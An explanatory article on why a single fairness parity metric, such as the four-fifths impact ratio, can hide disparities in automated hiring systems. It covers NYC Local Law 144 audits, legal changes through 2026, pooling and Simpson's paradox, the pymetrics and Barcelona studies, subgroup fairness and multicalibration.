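# Why a single fairness metric can miss continuing disparity in a deployed system

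## What is a fairness parity check, and who relies on one?

A fairness parity check compares one statistic across groups of people, and a system passes if the difference is within a tolerance. Organisations run these checks on automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, selects benefit claims for investigation or chooses who sees an advertisement. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects. The statistic is most often the selection rate, which is the share of each group that receives a given decision.

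Employers, software vendors, outside auditors and government agencies all rely on parity checks. The checks have a long history in hiring, where US federal agencies adopted a numerical rule in 1978. They are popular partly because they require only a record of who applied, who got through and which group each person belongs to. Organisations can run them without knowing whether the decisions were right, which they often don't know.

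### From scores to decisions

Many of these systems work in two steps. A model (a statistical formula fitted to past cases) gives each person a score, such as an estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely an applicant is to do well in a job. Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it moves forward. The threshold is chosen separately from the model, so the same model can lead to quite different outcomes for the same groups if one employer advances everyone above 50 and another only those above 80.

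Judging the decisions means setting them against the truth. Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and suppose the employer somehow knows which of them would do well in it. (In real hiring nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.) Each group then has its own two-by-two table, with decisions on one side and true outcomes on the other. Here each group's table takes up one row:

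| | Would do well, selected | Would do well, rejected | Would not do well, selected | Would not do well, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 200 |
| Group B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

The selection rate is 0.50 for group A (100 out of 200) and 0.40 for group B (40 out of 100). Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates, so this system does not have it. The impact ratio measures the gap by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For group B, it is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

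Those figures ignore who would do well. The next four do not.

| Metric | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that truly has the outcome | 120/200 = 0.60 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | Share selected among people who have the outcome | 90/120 = 0.75 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | Share selected among people who do not have it | 10/80 = 0.125 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
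| Precision | Share with the outcome among people selected | 90/100 = 0.90 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, is 0.10 for group A and 0.25 for group B in this example. Equalised odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups, and here neither does. A capable applicant from group A has a 75% chance of selection, while an equally capable one from group B has a 60% chance.

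A model is calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in each group. If the model in the example gives a high score to everyone it selects and a low score to everyone else, then 90% of high scorers in group A succeed, compared with 75% in group B. Among low scorers, 30% succeed in group A and 33% in group B. For an employer, a high score would therefore indicate a different likelihood of success depending on the applicant's group. These measures can also conflict with one another, so the choice of measure matters.

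### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Group B's impact ratio of 0.80 is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, the best-known tolerance in the field. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the enforcer of federal workplace discrimination law, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not if the rate is above four-fifths. If the employer in the example had selected one fewer person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the check would have failed.

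The word "generally" matters because the rule is guidance on when federal agencies will take an interest. The EEOC has described it as "merely a rule of thumb", as quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The agencies' *Questions & Answers* describes the guidelines as principles that the government will apply in its work, consistent with existing legal standards. A ratio below 0.8 does not establish unlawful discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the selection method is related to the job. A ratio above 0.8 does not give immunity either, because the same section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows that smaller differences may still constitute adverse impact where they are significant.

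Significance is the business of a second calculation that usually accompanies the ratio, the two-proportion z-test. It measures how hard it would be to put the gap down to chance. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers of applicants, and *p* for the selection rate of everybody together. Then

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if the true rates were equal. In the example, *p* is 140/300, or about 0.47, and the denominator is about 0.061, so the actual gap of 0.10 gives z = 1.64. If there were no underlying difference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. The usual cut-off is 1.96, which corresponds to one time in twenty, so the gap is not statistically significant. US courts have used a similar threshold since *Castaneda v. Partida*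 (1977), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation.

The ratio and the z-test can easily give conflicting results. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the impact ratio stays at 0.80 but z rises to 5.2. With 20,000 applicants in one group, 10,000 in the other and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio of 0.96 suggests little disparity, yet z is 3.3. With small samples, the reverse can happen. If an employer selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio of 0.6 suggests a large disparity, but z is only 0.9. The ratio measures the size of a gap regardless of sample size, and the z-test can flag a gap in a large sample that few people would care about, but neither shows what caused the gap.

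A non-significant result is also weak evidence of parity when the test had little chance of detecting a disparity. Detection power is the probability that a test flags a disparity of a given size when it exists. If the true selection rates were 50% and 40%, a z-test on 200 and 100 applicants would flag the difference only about 37% of the time. Testing every week does not simply solve this, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. With sequential tests, a monitoring team can check repeatedly as data arrive and still control the overall false alarm rate.

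### New York City's Local Law 144

For decades employers calculated these numbers privately, or for a regulator or a court. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers commission and publish them for commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software built on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules narrow this to tools whose output the employer relies on exclusively, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

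An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool in New York City must have an independent auditor examine it every year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes what the audit must include at minimum. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, there can be up to 23 groups. The employer then posts a summary on its website with the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each category and in none known, and the source of the data. It must also tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

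Many tools score people without selecting them, and for these the law substitutes a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This is an odd choice for hiring, where an employer may want only the top few applicants. If two groups of 100 applicants each have 50 people above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, or exact parity. But if the 20 highest scorers include 15 people from one group and five from the other, an employer that interviews only those 20 has an impact ratio of 0.33, which the published audit does not show.

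Local Law 144 sets no passing score. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 satisfies the law as long as the audit is done and the summary is posted, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to a bad result. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but the department does not enforce them and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The required audit also does not cover true outcomes, so an auditor can meet every requirement without calculating a true positive rate, a false positive rate or precision.

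The rules on data are even looser. An audit can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are filling different types of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The law does not require vendors to audit anything, but they can coordinate the data collection and arrange the independent audit. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data. The department has set no requirements for test data and no standard for statistical significance. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

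The result of any parity check depends on who chooses the data. There can be good reasons to pool data from many employers, since a small employer may hire too few people in a year for any statistic to mean much. But the pooled ratio is an average over many employers, thresholds and occupations, while a job seeker wants to know about one tool as one employer uses it for one job. The average may hide a model-level disparity, which is a difference between groups in what one particular model does. Researchers have found pooled hiring data that hid such a disparity.

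### What employers published

The first systematic look at compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), came within months. Wright and colleagues trained 155 student investigators at Cornell University to act as job seekers. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list of mostly firms that had hired the university's recent graduates. They spent up to half an hour on each between late October and early November 2023, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The results were similar for the 267 employers with openings in New York City, which had 14 reports and 12 notices.

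The researchers were careful not to conclude from this that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer for which the students found no report may have no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the report where nobody could find it. The public cannot tell these cases apart, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The students also submitted no applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants.

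The reports were strikingly favourable. The 18 postings contained 13 distinct reports, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubted that the tools were really that even-handed, because auditors interviewed for a companion study had said that many tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths rule. Some of those auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have a reason to hesitate, since the city requires them to publish a number that a plaintiff or a federal agency could use against them. This doesn't prove that favourable audits were more likely to be published, but it makes the published audits a poor guide to the unpublished ones.

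A year later, Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 separate audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one position. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, about 30 to a report, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any low ratio. One low ratio among thirty barely changes the first measure but is enough for an audit to count in the second. Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that one will fall below 0.8 by chance, so the 53% should not be read as the share of tools that discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none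 from sex alone.

Gerchick and colleagues were more troubled by the data behind the ratios. Of the reports, 75% used records from real use, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had so little evident connection with real applicants that they doubted whether the results reflected the tools' effects at all. The real data was also hard to interpret when it was pooled across employers, because readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer named in the report. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling may be an innocent explanation, but it would mean that the four employers' audits were partly the same audit. In 62% of audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer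 used the tool for.

In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out some applicants who did not state their race or sex. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those the auditor could classify. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by putting every unclassified applicant into one group and assuming first that the tool selected none of them, then that it selected all of them. In the example above, 20 unclassified applicants would put group B's selection rate anywhere between 40/120 and 60/120, and its impact ratio anywhere between 0.67 and 1.0. Across the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this method, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is deliberately harsh. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the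 known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

Vendors and auditors have nonetheless made broad claims based on these documents. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm gave a failing result.

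The city reviewed these postings only lightly. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

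Those 17 are potential breaches of the audit and publication rules, and they do not show that 17 tools were biased. The comparison shows that two public bodies could read the same short documents and disagree widely on whether they met a fairly mechanical standard. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026) also require a study of how such tools affect employees.

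### Where the law stands in late 2026

The four-fifths rule rests on disparate-impact liability, a legal doctrine that the US federal government is trying to abandon. Under this doctrine, an employer is liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Its statutory basis is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991.

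On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, federal agencies are to give such cases low priority, and the attorney general is to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws that impose similar liability.

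On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further, concluding that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to the department's summary, employers need only show that a selection practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Under this standard, people who sue must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. Former EEOC leaders dispute the opinion, arguing that a long line of Supreme Court decisions treats the disparate-impact provisions as enforceable and that the department relied on a concurrence no other justice joined (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*).

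The federal government is moving to withdraw the guidelines. Its personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring regulations effective 31 July, which NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says has limited consequences for private employers. For other employers, the law firm Ogletree Deakins found a rescission on the EEOC's agenda, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, though the agency had not issued the final rule when the firm wrote. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the statute, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring, because disparate-impact liability will remain after the guidelines for measuring it are gone.

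States have moved the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, maintain in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite them. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has also prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). If the federal guidelines were rescinded, New York City employers would still publish impact ratios, because the city's law does not depend on those guidelines, but readers would lose the official benchmark for interpreting the ratios.

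The European Union's AI Act instead puts the duty on the providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, but it does not prescribe a parity metric. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest.

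## How can pooled figures pass when single jobs or subgroups fail?

Gaps in opposite directions cancel when an auditor adds them. Suppose an employer fills two jobs, each with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.67 |
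| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fall well short of the four-fifths rule, and z is 8.9 for each, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet the pooled impact ratio shows exact parity, even though group A applicants are at a disadvantage for job 1.

### What a pooled rate averages

A group's pooled selection rate is an average of its rates at each job, with weights that depend on where its members apply. Write *s*ⱼ for the rate at which job *j* selects members of the group, and *w*ⱼ for the share of the group's applications that go to that job. The pooled rate is then

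*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … 

A group's pooled selection rate depends on how its applicants are spread across jobs, so pooled rates can match even when the same group does worse at every job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's for job 1, and 40% and 30% for job 2, which is harder to get. Group B's impact ratio is 0.75 at both. If 300 people from group A apply for job 1 and 900 for job 2, while 800 from group B apply for job 1 and 400 for job 2, the employer selects 600 of 1,200 people from each group, and the pooled ratio is 1.0. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total.

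Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. If job 1 selects 60% of applicants from each group and job 2 selects 30% from each, both jobs have parity. But if three-quarters of group A and only a quarter of group B apply for job 1, and the rest apply for job 2, the pooled selection rates are 52.5% for A and 37.5% for B, a ratio of 0.71.

A little algebra separates the two influences. With bars for the average of the two groups' values, the pooled gap is

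*S*(B) − *S*(A) = Σ *w̄*ⱼ [*s*ⱼ(B) − *s*ⱼ(A)] + Σ *s̄*ⱼ [*w*ⱼ(B) − *w*ⱼ(A)]

The first sum measures the effect of how the groups are treated at each job, and the second measures the effect of where the groups apply. In the example where group B did worse at both jobs, the first sum is −14.6 percentage points and the second is +14.6. A parity check on pooled data measures only their total, which is zero.

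### The pymetrics study

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

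Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. At the average position, about 58% of applicants were recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and a recruiter is unlikely to read them all.

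Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

Testing each position separately gives a different result from pooling them and is closer to the federal guidelines, which call for assessing adverse impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions, or 10.62% of the 772 with enough data to test. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications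 from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figures were 5.32% of positions, 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications. The summary also states that the tools "increase racial bias". The study cannot establish an increase because it has no record of whom the same employers would have rejected without the software.

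Stanford HAI illustrates the pooling problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel. In the real data, pooling seems to dilute the gaps instead, because they are large at a minority of positions and small at most others. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations at the 82 flagged positions if the models had recommended them at the rate of the most selected group. This shortfall is about 29 percentage points at those positions, but only 7.5 points across all applications from Black applicants. Adding 7.5 points to their pooled rate of 52.5% would bring it to 60%, slightly above the White rate, so the flagged positions are arithmetically enough to account for the whole pooled gap.

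Averages for groups of similar jobs can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. In business and financial occupations, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.834, but 13.9% of the positions tested had adverse impact. In computing and mathematical occupations, the average was 0.809, and 16.7% of positions had adverse impact. Architecture and engineering, with just eight positions to test, was the only occupational group where the average for Black applicants fell below 0.8. A vendor that reported averages by occupation instead of one pooled figure would still have missed most of what the study found.

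### How the study handled 772 tests

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false positives. If no position had a real disparity, 772 tests at the usual one-in-twenty level would still produce about 39 significant gaps, in one direction or the other. The ratio requirement would remove some of these, but chance gaps at small positions are often large.

Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It uses each result's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. The analyst ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th smallest with a limit of 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*. Every result up to the largest *k* that meets its limit counts as significant. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest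 p-value and about 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest.

The correction for multiple testing reduces the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. Some of the other 54 probably have real disparities, but their evidence is too weak to stand out among so many tests. Whether to apply the correction also depends on who is using the results. An employer that examines only its own position has run one test, so the number of other clients the vendor has is irrelevant. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant for enforcement, because the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers.

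The study's choice of reference group is less sound. Following the four-fifths rule, the study compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate at that position. The highest of several noisy rates is usually too high. Suppose four groups of 30 people apply and the model's true selection rate is 58% for every group. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 67%, so a group observed at 58% will have an impact ratio of 0.86 even though there is no real disparity. The z-test has the same flaw. When there is no real difference, a group of ordinary size has a 2.5% chance of trailing one preselected group by a "significant" margin, but about a 6% chance of trailing the highest of three groups by that margin. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't correct this because it takes the p-values as given.

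This bias probably doesn't explain most of the 82 positions. Hispanic applicants were about as numerous in the data as Black applicants, so their selection rates were about as noisy, and the study also compared them with the most selected group. Yet it found adverse impact against them at only six of 748 positions. White applicants are a poor check because they were often the reference group themselves, but their rate of adverse impact was lower still, at 0.46% of positions. A reanalysis with a fixed reference group would show how much the bias matters.

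Missing data are a larger limitation. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers excluded these applicants from the adverse-impact results and could not estimate their race statistically because they had no names. They also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. In all, 974 of the 1,746 positions have no result for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact for these reasons. They must have undercounted the people and positions affected, but the 10.62% could be too high or too low, since applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

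The study also has no data on how well anyone would have done the job, so it cannot show whether the models were valid predictors or whether an equally useful model with smaller gaps was available. It doesn't show what employers did with the recommendations either.

Even a check of every position can miss that some people are rejected everywhere they apply. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would be roughly 3%. Bommasani and colleagues also accounted for the actual rejection rate of each position, and still found more people rejected everywhere than independence would predict. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The excess among pymetrics applicants is partly due to the company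 reusing a person's game results for 330 days and using 42 of its models for more than one employer.

### Barcelona's public employment service

Pooling can also hide differences between the stages of a hiring process. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a city council agency that matches job seekers with employers. An agency analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, runs them through a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then interviews and hires. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

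Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The impact ratio was about 0.93. Shortlisting looked quite different when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
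| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For salaries below €15,000 the ratio was 1.01. The disadvantage was therefore concentrated in the better-paid and more secure jobs. Women's share also changed in opposite directions in different sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between the two stages. It fell significantly in three other sectors and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

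This example is less clear than the pymetrics data because the near-parity is in hiring and the low ratios are in shortlisting, so the comparison changes the stage as well as the level of detail. A pooled check of shortlisting might have found a gap. The hiring figure is also uncertain, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist. One candidate can appear in many pairings, so significance tests that treat every pairing as independent will overstate how certain the results are.

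The audit cannot separate the software's effect from the staff's. TalentClue's ranking method is proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditor had access to it. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used. The data also did not include qualifications or experience, so differences between candidates may explain some of the gap. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the results show unequal outcomes and do not identify a cause. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, a service such firms can sell. The audit was part of a research project funded by the European Union.

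An impact ratio calculated over five years pools different years, so it describes neither the beginning nor the end of the period. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%. Part of the narrowing came from a smaller share of people being shortlisted. If the overall rate is about midway between the two groups' rates, the impact ratio rose from around 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the lower overall rate alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The two groups' rates therefore also converged in relative terms, whatever the cause.

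Any comparison of selection rates would miss the absence of people aged 55 and over, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. They make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the dataset contains none of them. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the service failed to reach them, the search process excluded them or someone had removed them from the data.

### When race passes and gender passes

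The same cancellation that occurs between jobs can occur between groups of people. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by race and by gender, and a model that selects only Black men and white women.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

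The model has perfect demographic parity by race and by gender, yet it rejects every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result. It can happen unintentionally, because training a model to equalise rates by race and by gender does not require it to equalise them for combinations of the two.

The obvious remedy is to check the combinations, but their number grows quickly. With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are 2^*d* combinations, so ten attributes produce 1,024. Nor can an auditor demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the search to subgroups that some reasonably simple rule can define from protected attributes. They count a model as fair if, for every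 such subgroup *g*,

(share of the population in *g*) × (gap between *g*'s selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The same definition works for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people who do not have the outcome.

The first factor makes the standard achievable with limited data, but it also greatly weakens protection for small groups. With γ at 0.005, a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by one percentage point, while a group that makes up 1% may differ by 50 points. An organisation could meet this standard while treating a small minority very badly, so an auditor who cares about small groups also needs to check their actual gaps.

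An auditor can search for the worst subgroup without checking each one by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, the second model can do no better than always guessing the more common decision. If it does better, the rule it has learned describes a subgroup that the first model treats differently. In the example, the rule "Black man or white woman" would predict every decision correctly. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is essentially equivalent to this kind of prediction. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the worst subgroup in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work well enough in practice, but their failure to find a subgroup doesn't prove that none exists.

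Gerrymandering can arise by accident. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) used four datasets, on crime in US communities, bar exam results, student performance and income. They trained models to equalise false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then searched for subgroups with different rates. The models often had substantial subgroup disparities, so equalising rates for one attribute at a time does not guarantee equal rates for combinations of attributes. The researchers measured these disparities on the training data, and one dataset had only 396 records, so some of the disparities may not carry over to new people.

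Fixing the problem makes a model less accurate. In the 2017 experiments on the crime data, a model with an error rate of 12% had a worst size-weighted gap of 0.025, and removing the gap entirely raised the error rate to 21%. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time. There were many options between the 12% and 21% error rates, and choosing among them is a policy decision.

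In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues also found that 43.84% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.43% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. The share for Black applicants as a whole was 25.87%. These differences are not clear evidence of compounded disadvantage, because the pooled selection rates were 53.0% for Black women and 52.0% for Black men, close to the 52.5% for the whole group. Comparing more groups raises the highest selection rate at each position, partly by chance, which lowers the other groups' impact ratios. The samples also differ, because the figures for Black women and Black men include only applicants who reported both race and gender. The Barcelona audit gives somewhat clearer evidence that gender and age interact, since the impact ratio for women was 0.94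 among candidates aged 16–25 and 0.77 among those aged 46–55, although it did not fall steadily with age.

### Multicalibration

Calibration has a similar weakness, because a model can be calibrated for a whole group and still be badly wrong about people within it. Suppose a bank lends to a community of 1,000 people, of whom 500 have a 90% chance of repaying and 500 have a 30% chance. A model that gives everyone a score of 60% is perfectly calibrated for the community, since 60% of its members are expected to repay. If the bank lends only to people who score above 70%, it will turn away all 500 reliable borrowers.

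*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stronger requirement called multicalibration. The model must be approximately calibrated within every subgroup of a minimum size that a chosen class of rules, such as all combinations of up to four attributes, can pick out from the data. The rules may use any information, including income or repayment history, and the subgroups may overlap. If some rule in the class identifies the 500 reliable borrowers, giving them a score of 60% violates the requirement.

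Their method starts with any model and looks for a subgroup and a score level at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than a set tolerance. It moves those scores towards the observed average and repeats until it finds no more such gaps. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate, so the process must end, and the final model is no less accurate than the original. This is an advantage over rules that equalise error rates, which often reduce accuracy.

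The amount of data needed depends far more on the size of the smallest subgroup than on the number of subgroups. The simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, which they go on to improve, grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups but with the sixth power of one over the minimum size. Squaring the number of subgroups therefore doubles the bound, while halving the minimum size multiplies it by 64.

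Multicalibration has limits. It requires records of true outcomes, which an employer lacks for the applicants it rejected. It corrects a model that has learned too little from the data, but if the recorded outcomes are biased, the model will accurately reproduce that bias in every subgroup. It also allows selection rates and error rates to differ between groups.

### Certifying some groups and flagging others

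An auditor with an existing model and a limited sample needs to know which subgroup gaps are real. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) treats this as a multiple-testing problem with two tasks: certifying, which means giving evidence that a subgroup's gap is within some bound, and flagging, which means giving evidence that it exceeds a tolerance. Both require only the model's predictions and the true outcomes for people not in the training data.

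A false certificate could leave people exposed to a harmful model, so Cherian and Candès hold certification to the stricter standard, which requires all the bounds to be correct at once with a probability of, say, 95%. To set the width of the bounds, they use the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new sample. They draw a dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and calculate the error in each subgroup's estimated gap. They rescale these errors so that tiny groups don't dominate, then record the largest. They repeat this several hundred times and use the 95th percentile of the largest errors to set the margin for all the subgroups.

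The bootstrap is less conservative than the simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests and ignores overlap between groups. A sample of Black women and a sample of Black women under 25 contain many of the same people, so their errors tend to occur together, and the bootstrap accounts for this.

Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for flagging because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. That is reasonable if a flag leads to a closer look, but less so if it leads straight to a penalty.

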